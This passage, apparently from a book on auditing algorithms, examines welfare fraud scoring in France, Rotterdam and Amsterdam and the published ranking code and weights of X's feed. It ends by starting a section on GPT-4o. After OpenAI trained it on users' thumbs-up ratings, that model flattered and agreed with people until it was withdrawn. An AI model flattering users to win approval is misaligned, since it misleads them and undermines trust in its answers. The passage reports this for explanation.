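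## Welfare fraud scores whose code outsiders obtained

European welfare offices have scored people with much longer formulas than Kentucky's public twelve-question checklist, and have often refused to release those formulas. Over two years, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports sent such offices more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries, asking for the code, the training data, and the model file that holds the learned parameters (Lighthouse Reports, 2023).

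Outsiders obtained large parts of three systems, one run by the French family benefits office and the others by the cities of Rotterdam and Amsterdam. In each, a high score led a person to check the case, and the score alone did not reduce anyone's benefits.

### The French formula

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF) oversees family, housing and low-income benefits for 13.8 million households. Since 2010 it has used a program to score households, and inspectors use the scores to choose whom to check. Some inspectors visit homes unannounced, count toothbrushes to guess how many people live there, and go through bank records.

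Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition* describes a 2021 request for CNAF's code that produced a copy with the variables blacked out. In late 2022 the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net and the campaign group Changer de Cap persuaded France's commission on access to official documents that CNAF should release older versions. CNAF then gave La Quadrature and the newspaper *Le Monde* the complete versions from 2010 and 2014. It also sent *Le Monde* the version then in use, but with most of the names replaced by labels such as "variable_1", so a reader could follow the arithmetic but not tell which people it counted against.

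The arithmetic is simple. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France’s Mass Profiling Machine*, the 2014 version has 33 variables, such as the ages of a household's children and the benefits it receives. Each possible answer has a coefficient, a learned parameter between −0.81 and +0.89. The program adds up a household's coefficients to get a raw score $s$, then converts it into a number between 0 and 1:

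$$\text{risk score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

A raw score of 0 gives a risk score of 0.5. Since 89% of the people flagged by CNAF's model had risk scores of at least 0.6, the investigators used 0.6 as an approximate cut-off. That corresponds to a raw score of about 0.41, so one answer that adds 0.89 to the raw score could raise a household's risk score from 0.50 to 0.71, well above the cut-off. The same answer would raise the risk score of a household with a raw score of −3 only from 0.05 to 0.11.

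The coefficients alone showed that a high income sharply lowers the score, while youth, divorce, a low disposable income and children over 18 raise it. La Quadrature du Net's *CAF* also lists unemployment, high rent relative to income and living in a poor neighbourhood as factors that raise it. Receiving the disability allowance while working has one of the strongest effects. Some rules look arbitrary. A person who last emailed the office three or four months ago scores higher than one who did so last month or five months ago, and Lighthouse found that this difference could push someone from 0.52 to above the threshold.

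### Invented households

Every household has many traits at once, so a list of coefficients doesn't show who gets a high score. Lighthouse and *Le Monde* therefore invented households and ran the formula on them. They fixed the traits that defined a profile, such as having children and a certain income per person, and varied everything else to find the lowest and highest possible scores. A family with a stable income averaged 0.33, while a person who worked and received disability benefit averaged 0.66, which is above the threshold. La Quadrature also built typical profiles from the code and published an analysis of their limitations.

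These averages may not match a typical household's score. The journalists averaged the height of the curve between a profile's lowest and highest raw scores, which treats every raw score in between as equally common. Suppose a profile's raw scores could run from −4 to 2. Its average risk score would be 0.35, but if nearly all such households had raw scores near −2, a typical one would score 0.12. Only records of real households could show whether this happens, and the journalists had none. They themselves noted that some traits tend to occur together. Having a teenager raises the score, for example, but most parents of teenagers are over 34, which lowers it.

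Some older data was consistent with the profiles. CNAF's own analysis of checks in 2015 showed that single-parent families' share of the checks was more than twice their share of the population.

### What the French score predicts

CNAF trained the program to predict overpayments, whatever their cause, although people commonly call its output a fraud score. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026) reports that only 7% of the checks prompted by the score in 2024 ended in a finding of fraud. It defines the target as an overpayment of at least €600 in total that lasted at least six months. Lighthouse, working from a training manual, had described the threshold as €600 a month, which would be six times as strict. Readers can't tell from the scoring code which definition is right, because the code contains the coefficients but not the label used to fit them.

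CNAF chose to exclude underpayments from the target because 60% of overpayments are still uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. That difference is relevant, but an office could still decide that money it owes poor households is worth looking for.

Setting the threshold in euros also directs the most scrutiny to the households that receive the most in benefits, an effect that CNAF itself describes as mechanical. A 10% mistake on benefits of €1,400 a month adds up to €840 in six months, while the same mistake on €200 a month adds up to €120.

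CNAF trained the model on households it had checked at random, which is a good answer to the common criticism that the records used to train such programs simply repeat inspectors' old suspicions. In the sample for the latest version, 42% of households that received more than €250 a month of the *prime d'activité*, a top-up for low earners, had the kind of overpayment the model is meant to detect, compared with 4% of households with at least twice the minimum wage.

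The score also seems to help inspectors find mistakes. Of the households it had flagged since 2019, 35% had to repay something, compared with about 15% in random checks from 2016 and 2017. The comparison is rough because the periods differ. The traits the program looks for have a clear connection with overpayments, though Lighthouse wrote that they "have no apparent connection with fraud".

### Whether CNAF meant to target the poor

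La Quadrature says that the algorithm "deliberately targets the most precarious". It quotes a CNAF anti-fraud manager who wrote, years before the program existed, that the benefits themselves generate the risk, especially those linked to precarious lives. The quotation is good evidence that managers could foresee whom the program would select, but weaker evidence that they wanted to select those people. A high coefficient for disabled people who work might reflect hostility towards them, or rules that are hard to follow when earnings vary.

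CNAF told the journalists that it used its variables "without discriminatory intent" and that it aimed to sort files by complexity. It claimed that statistics justified the variables but gave the journalists no evidence. Its director, Nicolas Grivel, confirmed that CNAF had never audited any of its models for bias. A former director had called the algorithm "the opposite of discrimination" because "no one can explain why a file is targeted". The released code undermines that defence, since anyone with a household's answers can use it to list the coefficients that produced the household's score.

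### The version published in 2026

In January 2026 CNAF introduced a new version and published its code. The new formula leaves out sex, nationality, address and records of how often people contact the office. CNAF considered including disability benefits, but statistical selection eliminated them.

CNAF's explanatory note gives the coefficients as odds ratios, which are the exponentials of the coefficients and multiply a household's odds of a large, long overpayment. The new version has one formula for the months before CNAF began filling in people's income declarations for them and another for the months since. Under the earlier formula, an invented worker on about the minimum wage might have these multipliers:

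- 1.1 for the level of income
- 2.7 for a top-up of more than €250 a month
- 1.5 for total benefits of between €200 and €1,400 a month
- 1.9 for having answered a question about maintenance payments

Together they come to about 8.5. A couple who both work (0.8), earn more than twice the minimum wage (0.5), receive few benefits and have no such question to answer would have a multiplier of 0.4. If the two households were otherwise identical, the worker's odds would be about 21 times the couple's. For instance, if the couple's odds were 1 to 40, the worker's would be roughly 1 to 2.

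The name of the maintenance variable, for example, misleadingly suggests that it is about separated parents. The multiplier is 1.9 for everyone who has to answer the maintenance question, whether or not they report receiving any. The question is part of the quarterly income declaration for two low-income benefits, so the variable seems mainly to identify people who have to file that form.

The code contains details that the explanatory note leaves out. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court brief, notes that the variable for student children covers only those over 16, which the lawyers learned from the code. It also relies on an internal CNAF study from October 2025, which found that single mothers and households with foreign nationals were over-represented among the top 5% of scores, although the new formula uses neither sex nor nationality. No one could have found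 this by reading the code. CNAF's statisticians needed records of real households, much as the Court of Appeal needed facts about Hillingdon's population. CNAF has since disputed the study's reliability in court.

### Is the score a decision?

CNAF's main defence is that the score only helps people decide which households to check. Inspectors receive a list of households in descending order of score, but they also use other information and plan efficient routes for home visits, so they can pass over a household near the top. Most of CNAF's checks are automatic comparisons with other agencies' data. In 2024 the score prompted 166,000 checks, which was less than 1% of the total, but it prompted 46% of the checks that inspectors made in person.

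CNAF also argues that any other selection method would produce its own pattern of checks. It says random selection would lead to more checks on households with no income, which are less likely to make mistakes when declaring income.

Inspectors check almost every household in the top 1% of scores, according to minutes of CNAF's ethics committee quoted by La Quadrature. The place of these households on the list practically settles whether they are checked, whatever freedom inspectors have to choose, but the inspector still has to find out whether anything is wrong.

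In October 2024, 15 organisations challenged the scoring before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. They argue that the program discriminates and that, under European data-protection law, calculating such an influential score already counts as a decision. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reported in January that the number of organisations had grown to 25, that France's official ombudsman had supported the claim of discrimination, and that a hearing was likely in the spring.

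The claimants' application, which Amnesty International (2024) published in English, challenges CNAF's refusal in September 2024 to stop using the scoring. The version then in use was the one with the hidden names, and La Quadrature was still asking for its full code in late January 2026. The lawyers also argued, as a fallback, on the basis of the new version, which they could read.

### Rotterdam's women and weak Dutch speakers

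Rotterdam scored its welfare recipients with a program built by the consultancy Accenture. There were roughly 30,000 recipients, according to a *WIRED* article that the Rainforest Journalism Fund republished. City officials considered the scores when they decided whom to investigate. The city agreed to show journalists how the program worked and, as Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) reports, accidentally sent them the training data too.

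This program is harder to read than the French one. *Rotterdam Risk Scores* explains that the program uses gradient boosted decision trees. Each tree is made of yes-or-no questions, as in Dix's lending example. Training adds small trees one after another, each correcting some of the errors left by the earlier ones, and the score combines them all. The question about sex might come only after one about age in one tree, and only after one about housing in another, so no single number shows how much being a woman affects the score.

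The journalists therefore had to run the program. Lighthouse Reports designed an experiment to see how it treated different groups. The basic step in such a test is to score a person, change one trait, keep everything else the same and score the person again:

$$\Delta = f(x \text{ with the trait}) - f(x \text{ without it})$$

In the French formula, changing a given answer alters every household's raw score by the same amount. In a model made of trees, the effect of a change depends on the person's other traits, so a trait can matter a great deal for one person and not at all for another. A tester who has the training data can try the change on many realistic people instead of a few invented ones.

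Being a woman and speaking poor Dutch both counted against people. Lighthouse and *WIRED*, in an article that the Rainforest Journalism Fund republished, concluded that the system discriminated by gender and ethnicity. The conclusion about ethnicity rests partly on language, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. Changing only one trait and comparing the scores gives strong evidence that a program responds to that trait, but it can't show whether people with the trait make more mistakes. It can also create unlikely people, such as a fluent Dutch speaker whose other records still describe a newcomer who needs an interpreter.

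The inputs also included caseworkers' impressions. A caseworker might note signs of low self-esteem because a person needed help, and the program could treat the note as a reason for suspicion. The program couldn't interpret written comments, so some were entered only as a yes or no for whether a comment existed, which made a kind remark indistinguishable from a damning one. To learn this from the list of inputs, a reader would also have had to know how the city turned comments into numbers.

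### Learning from past investigations

Rotterdam trained its program on people it had already investigated, which is riskier than CNAF's use of random checks. Suppose that 10% of claims contain mistakes in each of two districts. In one, officials check 200 people at random and find 20 mistakes. In the other, they act only on strong tips, check 40 people and also find 20. A program trained on those checks would estimate that half the claims in the second district contain mistakes. If the city instead counted everyone it had never checked as having made no mistakes, a district could look worse just because officials had checked more of its residents. Either way, residents' scores would depend partly on how officials had chosen whom to check.

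An investigator can't detect bias in how officials chose the training cases by running the finished program, because it repeats whatever pattern it learned from those cases. The investigator needs the training records and has to know how officials chose the people in them. Even then, the records don't show what officials would have found if they had investigated the people they left out.

Rotterdam paused the program in 2021, after outside auditors warned that some of its data could produce biased results and that people couldn't tell whether it had flagged them. The program scored tens of thousands of people, and officials investigated some of them. Journalists have sometimes overstated this. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, wrote that the city used it "to deny tens of thousands of people welfare benefits". The consequences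 could still be serious. Lighthouse reports that small errors led to reduced benefits, large repayment demands and sometimes the loss of all support, which nobody could have learned from the model file.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair version

In 2021, Amsterdam set out to build Smart Check, a program that would catch mistakes without treating any group unfairly. It assessed new welfare applications before the city had paid anything. The city sought advice from the Participatieraad, a citizens' council on work and income. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes the council's contribution as valuable.

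According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, where public bodies describe their algorithms, Smart Check used 15 data points to label an application as "research-worthy" or not. An employee then checked the result. Like Rotterdam, Amsterdam trained the program on historical records. Early tests showed that the first version wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others.

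The city's developers responded by changing how much each old case counted in training. Suppose 50 of 100 past applications from migrants needed investigation, compared with 30 of 100 from Dutch nationals. If training counts each of those 50 as three-sevenths of a case, they add up to about 21 cases against the other 50, and the rate for migrants also becomes 30%. Choosing that weight involves a judgement that the old difference shouldn't carry over to new applicants. The weight would appear in the training code, but someone who had only the finished program would see only slightly different parameters.

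The revised version looked better in testing, so the city tried it on real applications from April to July 2023. MIT Technology Review (2025), working with Lighthouse and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, obtained several versions of the program and data on how it had assessed real applicants. In the pilot, the program wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. The city concluded that it was neither fair nor effective enough and dropped it.

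A correction that works on old records can fail on new applicants for several reasons. The new applicants may differ from the old ones, and a change that evens out results by nationality can leave or create a difference by sex. The city also had to choose among measures of fairness that conflict, as they did in the COMPAS dispute. Chance may also have played some part, because a few months of applications are a small sample.

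Stopping the program didn't make Amsterdam's decisions fair. Caseworkers still had to choose which applications to investigate, and they may have their own biases. The city could measure those only by collecting the same kind of data about the caseworkers' choices. But the pilot let the city discover the problem after four months, while CNAF had used its scores for more than a decade without an audit for bias.

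### Could anyone have known beforehand?

van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that people could have identified Rotterdam's biases before the city used the program. On their account, it would have been enough to examine the categories in it and set them against the history of Dutch welfare, with its assumptions about race and gender. The table shows what investigators learned from each kind of material in the three cases.

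| Material | France | Rotterdam | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code or list of inputs | Which answers raise the score, and by how much | Which facts about people the program uses | Which 15 data points the program uses |
| Running the program | Scores of invented households | Effects of changing sex or language | Results of early tests for bias |
| Data about people | Single mothers and foreign nationals over-represented in high scores | Who had come under investigation before | Wrong flags among real applicants |
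| Documents and interviews | The €600 target, the reasons for it and how inspectors use the list | How investigations affected people | Why the city revised the program and then dropped it |

The argument is persuasive for Rotterdam. A critic who saw sex and language skill among the inputs, and knew whom Dutch officials had tended to suspect, would have had good reason to demand a test, but would still have needed that test to learn how strongly the program responded to either trait. In Amsterdam, the same history might have led a critic to expect the first version's bias against migrants, and perhaps the later bias against women. It would not have led the critic to expect that the corrected program would wrongly flag Dutch nationals.

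## The ranking formula of X's feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published the code that assembles its "For You" feed, which users see by default when they open the app. No law required it to do so, whereas campaigners had to go through an official commission to get CNAF's old formulas. In the 2023 version, a program gathered about 1,500 posts for each request, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed, and gave each post a score that largely decided its place in the feed.

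One part of the score comes from a model trained on users' behaviour. The other part is the ranking weights, which are numbers people at the company set to control how much each kind of reaction counts.

### What X has published

In March 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company put much of its code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. Twitter wrote in a blog post that it had aimed for "the highest possible degree of transparency". It left out the code for advertisements and anything that might endanger users or help people abuse the platform. DW quoted Musk promising to go further and open "literally everything that contributes to showing a tweet" within weeks.

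The 2023 release included the ranking weights in an explanatory file, but not the trained model or the data. In a post at NYU CSMaP, a research centre on social media and politics, Messing complained that the released code was "missing specifics".

Musk had also said that the algorithm would change "every 24 to 48 hours". Bekavac and Mayer (2026), researchers at the University of St. Gallen, count only two substantive updates to the published code, in July 2023 and September 2025. The 2025 announcement, as quoted in The American Bazaar, contained the same line about the highest possible degree of transparency, word for word. The update added 65,319 lines of code and connected the feed to Grok, X's own language model. This time the ranking weights were listed by name, but all were set to zero.

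In January 2026 X published a rewritten system that uses Phoenix, a model based on Grok's design, to predict users' reactions. Musk promised a new release every four weeks, according to PPC Land (2026). X again left out the weights, citing "security reasons". In May X added a "runnable end-to-end inference pipeline" (X, 2026), which lets outsiders run the ranking steps in order. The May code still contains a weighted sum of 22 actions, according to the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale, whose writer had assumed that Phoenix had replaced the sum.

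The largest release came on 13 August 2026. According to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is 40 times more valuable than a like", 2026), it contained the weights X was using at the time, the code that filters posts, and the code that trains Phoenix. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* relays an estimate that the published code grew 10 to 15 times larger.

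### The sum behind the feed

For each post, the model predicts how likely a particular user is to reply to it, repost it, like it and so on. The program multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

$$S = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of reaction $k$, and $w_k$ is its weight. The model learns the probabilities from records of what users did with earlier posts, while the company chooses the weights. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe the predictions as a forecasting task and the worth of each reaction as "a judgment made by the platform". The weights also meet the test for a value judgement that Kraemer and colleagues proposed, because two engineers who agreed about every probability could still want different weights.

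In 2023 the weight was 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. A reply therefore counted as much as 27 likes or 13.5 reposts. Some accounts, including Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), give the figure as 27 reposts, which doesn't match these weights. A reply that the post's author then engaged with had a weight of 75, as much as 150 likes.

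To see what the reply weight does, suppose the model makes these predictions about how one user will respond to two posts. Post A might be a complaint about parking, and post B a photo of a puppy.

| | Reply | Repost | Like | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Post B | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

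Under the 2023 weights, A's score is 13.5 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 0.33, and the parking complaint comes first. If the company cuts the reply weight to 5 and keeps the other weights the same, the puppy post comes first by a wide margin. The two posts swap places at a reply weight of about 10.6. The user's predicted behaviour is the same in every case, so the company could not learn from the data which order is right.

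The predictions soon change, though, because the ranking affects the data the model learns from next. If the puppy post keeps ranking higher, the model will get plenty of data on how people respond to puppies and less on how they respond to parking.

X tries to stop organised groups from exploiting negative reactions. Antipov reports that a negative reaction affects ranking only if the post appeared in the person's home feed. People who find a post through a link in a group chat and report it together should therefore have less influence on its ranking. Their reports might still affect it through X's moderation or safety systems.

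### What a weight of −234 means

The weights published in August 2026 differ from those of 2023, which PostEverywhere, a company that sells social media tools, lists in full.

| Predicted reaction | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | not listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74, for negative feedback in general | −43.2 |
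| Report | −369 | −234 |

The weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will report or like a post, not the number of people who have already done so. Users soon divided 234 by 0.5 and told one another that a single report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a note to the code the day after the release explaining why this is wrong. The 2023 formula also used predictions, as Li and Gao explain, although a researcher quoted by Engadget described it as adding up real likes and shares.

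According to X's note, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If it were exactly a thousand times less likely, and the average probability of a like were $p$, likes would add $0.5p$ to a typical post's score and reports would subtract $0.234p$. Reports would then matter less than half as much as likes for a typical post, even though their weight is 468 times as large. They would matter a great deal for the rare post with a high predicted probability of being reported.

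JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the repository, points out that the weights allow for how common each reaction is. Each weight therefore both corrects for a reaction's rarity and reflects how much the company wants it. Antipov's headline about copied links is right about the formula, but it doesn't show that X values a copied link 40 times as much as a like. To separate rarity from value, a reader would need the average probability of each reaction, which depends on X's users. The threshold in the cell counter had the same problem, because only someone who knew what the scores meant could infer a ratio of harms from 0.10.

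Only the ratios between the weights affect how the sum orders posts, since doubling every weight would double every score. A later change to one weight therefore has to be compared with changes to the others. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread for people who post on X professionally, followed the penalty for "not interested" through the releases of autumn 2026. It rose from 43.2 in August to 47.52, 52.272, 53.07 and finally 55.72. Mick presented the last step as a harsher penalty, and it was harsher than the week before. But the weight on a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708 since August, so the penalty had fallen from the equivalent of about 86 likes to about 79.

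The first two increases were each exactly 10%. That looks more like a manual adjustment than the result of a new measurement of how rarely people press the button, although the releases Mick describes don't show which it was.

### After the sum

The program then adjusts the scores. It multiplies the score of a post from an account the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75. To stop one author from filling the feed, it keeps the full score of that author's first post, 62.5% of the second's and about 44% of the third's, and never less than 25%. It can also lift a post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place, so that some people see it. These rules favor accounts the viewer follows, variety and authors with few followers, and X could change any of them without retraining the model.

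JOPR found that X also adds 15 to the reply weight of 5 for original posts by people who follow each other. Suppose the parking complaint comes from such a friend and the puppy post from a stranger. The complaint now scores 20 × 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.05, or 0.46, while the puppy post's score falls from 0.26 to about 0.20, so the complaint ranks higher again. The reply weight for friends' posts is therefore higher than it was in 2023, although the table of basic weights shows a large cut.

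A separate set of rules determines whether a post may appear at all. Posts from strangers have to pass 26 checks that don't apply to posts from accounts the viewer follows. One uses a spam detector tuned to catch as much spam as possible, so it also flags more innocent posts. The makers of the cell counter faced the same choice between misses and false alarms. X accepts more false alarms among strangers because a false alarm about a followed account would hide something the viewer had asked to see. An author whose post fails one of these checks may still get replies from followers while new readers stop arriving.

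### Following a post back through the code

The September 2025 release has roughly 615,000 lines of code. Bekavac and Mayer concluded that nobody could realistically audit it by starting at the beginning, and that even a complete reading would miss most of what drives the feed. They developed a method they call a backwards walk. The auditor first uses the company's public statements to pick out components worth inspecting, such as the paid badge. The auditor then starts from the finished feed and traces each decision back to whatever produced it, checking along the way that the feed really uses each piece of code. The trace ends either inside the published code or at something the company has kept back.

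They sort the components into four classes by how much a reader can find out:

| Class | What the reader can see | Example in X's code |
|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The rule and its values | Posts older than 48 hours are out |
| II, parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the values in use | How far to mark down posts from strangers |
| III, interface only | A request to a hidden service, and the kind of answer it returns | Grok's labels for posts |
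| IV, opaque | A name | The list of "evergreen" posts |

Hillingdon's housing rule would be in Class II if a programmer kept the number ten in a separate file and the council released only the code. X chooses some posts as "evergreen" and gives them extra routes into people's feeds. X's release contains some of these routes, switched off by default, but no account of who chooses the posts or how.

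Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends, places where code that runs depends on something missing from the release. The most important were the models that predict reactions and the 30 ranking weights. The published weights are all zero, which would give every post a score of zero, so X must have supplied other values when the program ran. The code does limit those values. The weight on reports can lie anywhere between −20,000 and 0, so a reader can tell that a report never raises a post's score, but not how much it lowers it.

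The auditors also found 36 references to parameters that the release never defined. They belonged to sections from 2023 that the new feed never used, though they had looked like further dead ends. They included the 17 weights of the 2023 formula, as well as filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. Bekavac and Mayer write that without the check on whether code is in use, their method would have produced findings about mechanisms that X no longer ran.

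### The paid badge

Twitter once gave a blue checkmark to well-known accounts after confirming who they were, but X sells it with a subscription. If a subscriber had the badge, the 2023 code multiplied their posts' scores by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for those who didn't. In the example, a friend's post with a score of 0.10 would have risen to 0.40 if the friend subscribed, overtaking the parking complaint at 0.33. Quadrupling the scores didn't necessarily bring subscribers four times as many readers, because a post already at the top gained nothing and one far down might have stayed out of sight.

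By 2025 the multipliers had been removed or remained only in code that no longer ran, but the prediction model still received an author's badge status as an input. The model may have learned to raise the scores of authors with the badge, lower them, or make little use of the badge. Anyone could read the advantage of paying as two numbers in 2023, but any advantage that remained in 2025 was in the learned parameters, which X had not released.

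Bekavac and Mayer suggest a test for this like the one journalists used in Rotterdam. Someone with access to the model could score matched posts with the badge switched on and off. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because the checkmark's design misled people into thinking X had verified the account, but the decision didn't deal with ranking.

### Labels without definitions

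When X turns the feature on, the 2025 code attaches 13 pieces of information from Grok to each post, including whether it is spam, violent or "low quality", and how much it counts as "slop", a word for worthless machine-made material. The published code contains the filters that remove posts with some of these labels, but not the instructions that define them for Grok. If "spam" includes clumsy or repetitive wording, the spam filter disadvantages people who write in a second language, whereas few readers would mind a filter that removed only repeated advertisements.

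A name is poor evidence of how something is defined. Bekavac and Mayer give an example from Meta, whose AI agent Muse receives a list of blocked websites under the heading of safety. The list includes the sites of *The New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press.

One of Grok's labels records whether a post leans left or right. A programmer's comment beside it reads "Does not affect the recommendations", and the auditors found nothing in the release to contradict this. No filter or score uses the label. But if X turns on logging, the system can record how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts each viewer receives. Outsiders can't tell from the code alone what other parts of the company might do with those counts.

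Publishing Grok's instructions wouldn't let auditors fully check the labels either. A language model may label the same post differently on a second try. X stores the first label and reuses it, so auditors would also need the stored labels.

### Which gaps the August release closed

The August 2026 release included the ranking weights and adjustments such as the 0.75 for strangers' posts, which moves both from Class II to Class I. It also included the rules that filter posts, the names of the labels that trigger those rules, and the program that trains Phoenix. X supplied artificial data and smaller versions of the model so that people could try the system on their own computers.

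X did not publish the parameters that Phoenix had learned from its users, or the instructions behind Grok's labels. Given the predictions, an outsider can now work out how the program would rank two posts, but can't obtain the predictions for a real user. It is also as hard as before to check what "spam" means.

New gaps can also open as the system changes. In November X introduced labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. X states that when a post has the reply label, "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post". That would be a significant change of policy, because it separates replies people want to write from replies an author has pushed for. Mick found nearly everything needed for the rule in the public code except the last switch, and so couldn't confirm that it was in force.

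### The case for openness and the objections to it

X presents the releases as a way for users to check its conduct. In August, the company said that users should be able to find out for themselves whether it was holding back their posts, Social Media Today reported. Keith Coleman, its vice-president of product, suggested that users give a chatbot the code and their own account data and ask what affects their posts. X also began testing a tool that shows users the labels it has applied to their account and posts over the past month, which users could not learn from the code alone.

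Musk made the strongest promise in 2023, when he wrote that any interested person would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users", without relying on the company's statements. He has also said, fairly, that no other large social network does as much. The 2023 formula gave negative feedback such a high weight that users could improve their feeds by spending some time marking posts they didn't want, according to an analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

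Several researchers have questioned how much the published code reveals. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget after the January release that publishing "redacted" code gives a pretence of transparency, since nobody can use it for a real audit. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, said that he had the code to run the algorithm but not the model. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon wanted the training data, because a model trained on biased data may be biased whatever the rest of the code looks like. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, Gregor Wiedemann objected that the move to a Grok-based model had made the system less transparent than it seemed.

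The August release answered part of Thickstun's complaint by including the weights. It was less useful to Lazzaroni and Foroughifar, who needed what the model had learned and the data it had learned from. Outsiders also can't confirm from released code alone that the published program is the one that runs. A direct test of Musk's promise would be to predict some users' feeds from the code and compare the predictions with what those users saw, but that requires the live model.

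Secrecy can also be useful, because spammers who know the exact rules can write posts that barely satisfy them. Bekavac and Mayer accept that a platform has reason to withhold some thresholds, but they object that a reader of the release can't tell which omissions protect users and which protect the company.

### Would different weights make a better feed?

Much of the public argument about the formula has been over the size of the weights. Li and Gao think the decision to add the reactions together matters more. In a sum, more of one reaction can make up for less of another at a fixed rate. Under the 2023 weights, a post that lost 0.01 in its probability of a reply could recover its score with an extra 0.27 in its probability of a like. With a reply weight of 5, it would need only 0.10. Changing the weights changes how many likes are needed, but enough likes will always make up for the lost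 replies. Under Hillingdon's two lines, by contrast, no amount of need could make up for a short stay.

Li and Gao call this engagement fungibility and connect it with misinformation. They class likes and reposts as fast reactions that need little thought, and replies and quote posts as slow ones. They sorted posts on X about the 2024 American election by the credibility of the websites the posts linked to. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up on average 33.0% of the engagement with low-credibility posts and 46.4% with high-credibility ones. A formula that lets likes substitute for replies should therefore help the less credible sources.

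To test the idea, they rebuilt the 2023 ranking system, fitted a simulation to the election posts and compared different ways of calculating the score. New weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility posts and sometimes increased it. What worked was a gate that reduces a post's score unless the model expects enough slow reactions. A simple version would be

$$S_{\text{gated}} = S \times \min\left(1, \frac{S_{\text{slow}}}{\tau}\right)$$

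where $S_{\text{slow}}$ is the part of the score that comes from replies and quotations, and $\tau$ is a threshold. With a reply weight of 5, the parking complaint gets 0.10 from replies and the puppy gets 0.01. If $\tau$ is 0.05, the complaint keeps its full score of 0.16, while the puppy keeps a fifth of its 0.26, or about 0.05. However many likes the model expected for the puppy, its lack of replies would still hold it back.

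In the simulation, the gate moved attention away from low-credibility posts without reducing overall engagement, and this result held in 46 variations of the set-up. However, this was a simulation, and X has since replaced the system it modeled. A website's credibility is also only a stand-in for whether a post is true.

The weakest step is the assumption that a reply shows thought. Typing an insult takes longer than pressing a heart, but it may not take more reflection. A post that makes people furious would pass the gate easily, and a harmless post can fail it, as in the puppy example. Li and Gao also leave the platform to choose the threshold $\tau$, so their remedy changes the form of the company's judgement without removing it.

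### What experiments on the feed found

In a randomised experiment on real feeds, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that ranking by engagement amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side. Users said they did not want these posts, as Li and Gao note in their review. Engagement is a faulty proxy label for what people want to see, much as cost was for medical need. People reply to things that annoy them, so a model that predicted those replies perfectly would only be better at finding annoying posts.

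In August 2026 404 Media covered another study, which found that X's algorithm promotes ragebait, meaning posts designed to make people angry, and affects Democrats more. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the algorithm had once favoured replies but that "this is no longer true". The basic weights partly support him, since the weight on replies fell from 13.5 to 5 while the weights on likes and reposts stayed the same. But a reply still has ten times the weight of a like, and X raised the reply weight to 20 for posts between people who follow each other. The formula also doesn't distinguish friendly replies from hostile ones.

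The two lines of research support opposite changes to the reply weight. A company worried about hostility has a reason to lower it, while one worried about misinformation has a reason, if Li and Gao are right, to make some slow reaction compulsory. No single number would satisfy both concerns, and X has not explained how it weighed them when it chose 5.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested the feed's political effects on nearly 5,000 users, without X's cooperation. They switched the algorithm on for some users who had been reading posts in chronological order, and off for some who had been using it. According to the summary in Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), turning the algorithm on moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction, and the shift persisted after they went back to the chronological feed. The algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and activists and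 ranked traditional news outlets lower.

In a further experiment, researchers used a browser extension to move posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the algorithmic feed. This affected how people felt about the opposing party, so the order of a feed can matter even when the same kinds of post are available.

The conservative tilt has appeared in other studies. Before Musk took over, Twitter's own researchers found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. Yet Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the 2025 code that filtered or scored posts by their political leaning. The tilt could come from the predictions, if posts by conservative activists draw more reactions, or from the way the program gathers posts before it scores them. Researchers with access to the live model could score the same posts under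 several sets of weights and see whether the tilt remained.

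## A chatbot that learned to flatter from its users' ratings

X uses people's reactions to decide which posts to show first, and OpenAI has used them to change what ChatGPT writes. Users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, and in April 2025 OpenAI added those clicks to the signals it used to train GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version praised people and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

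### Five days in April

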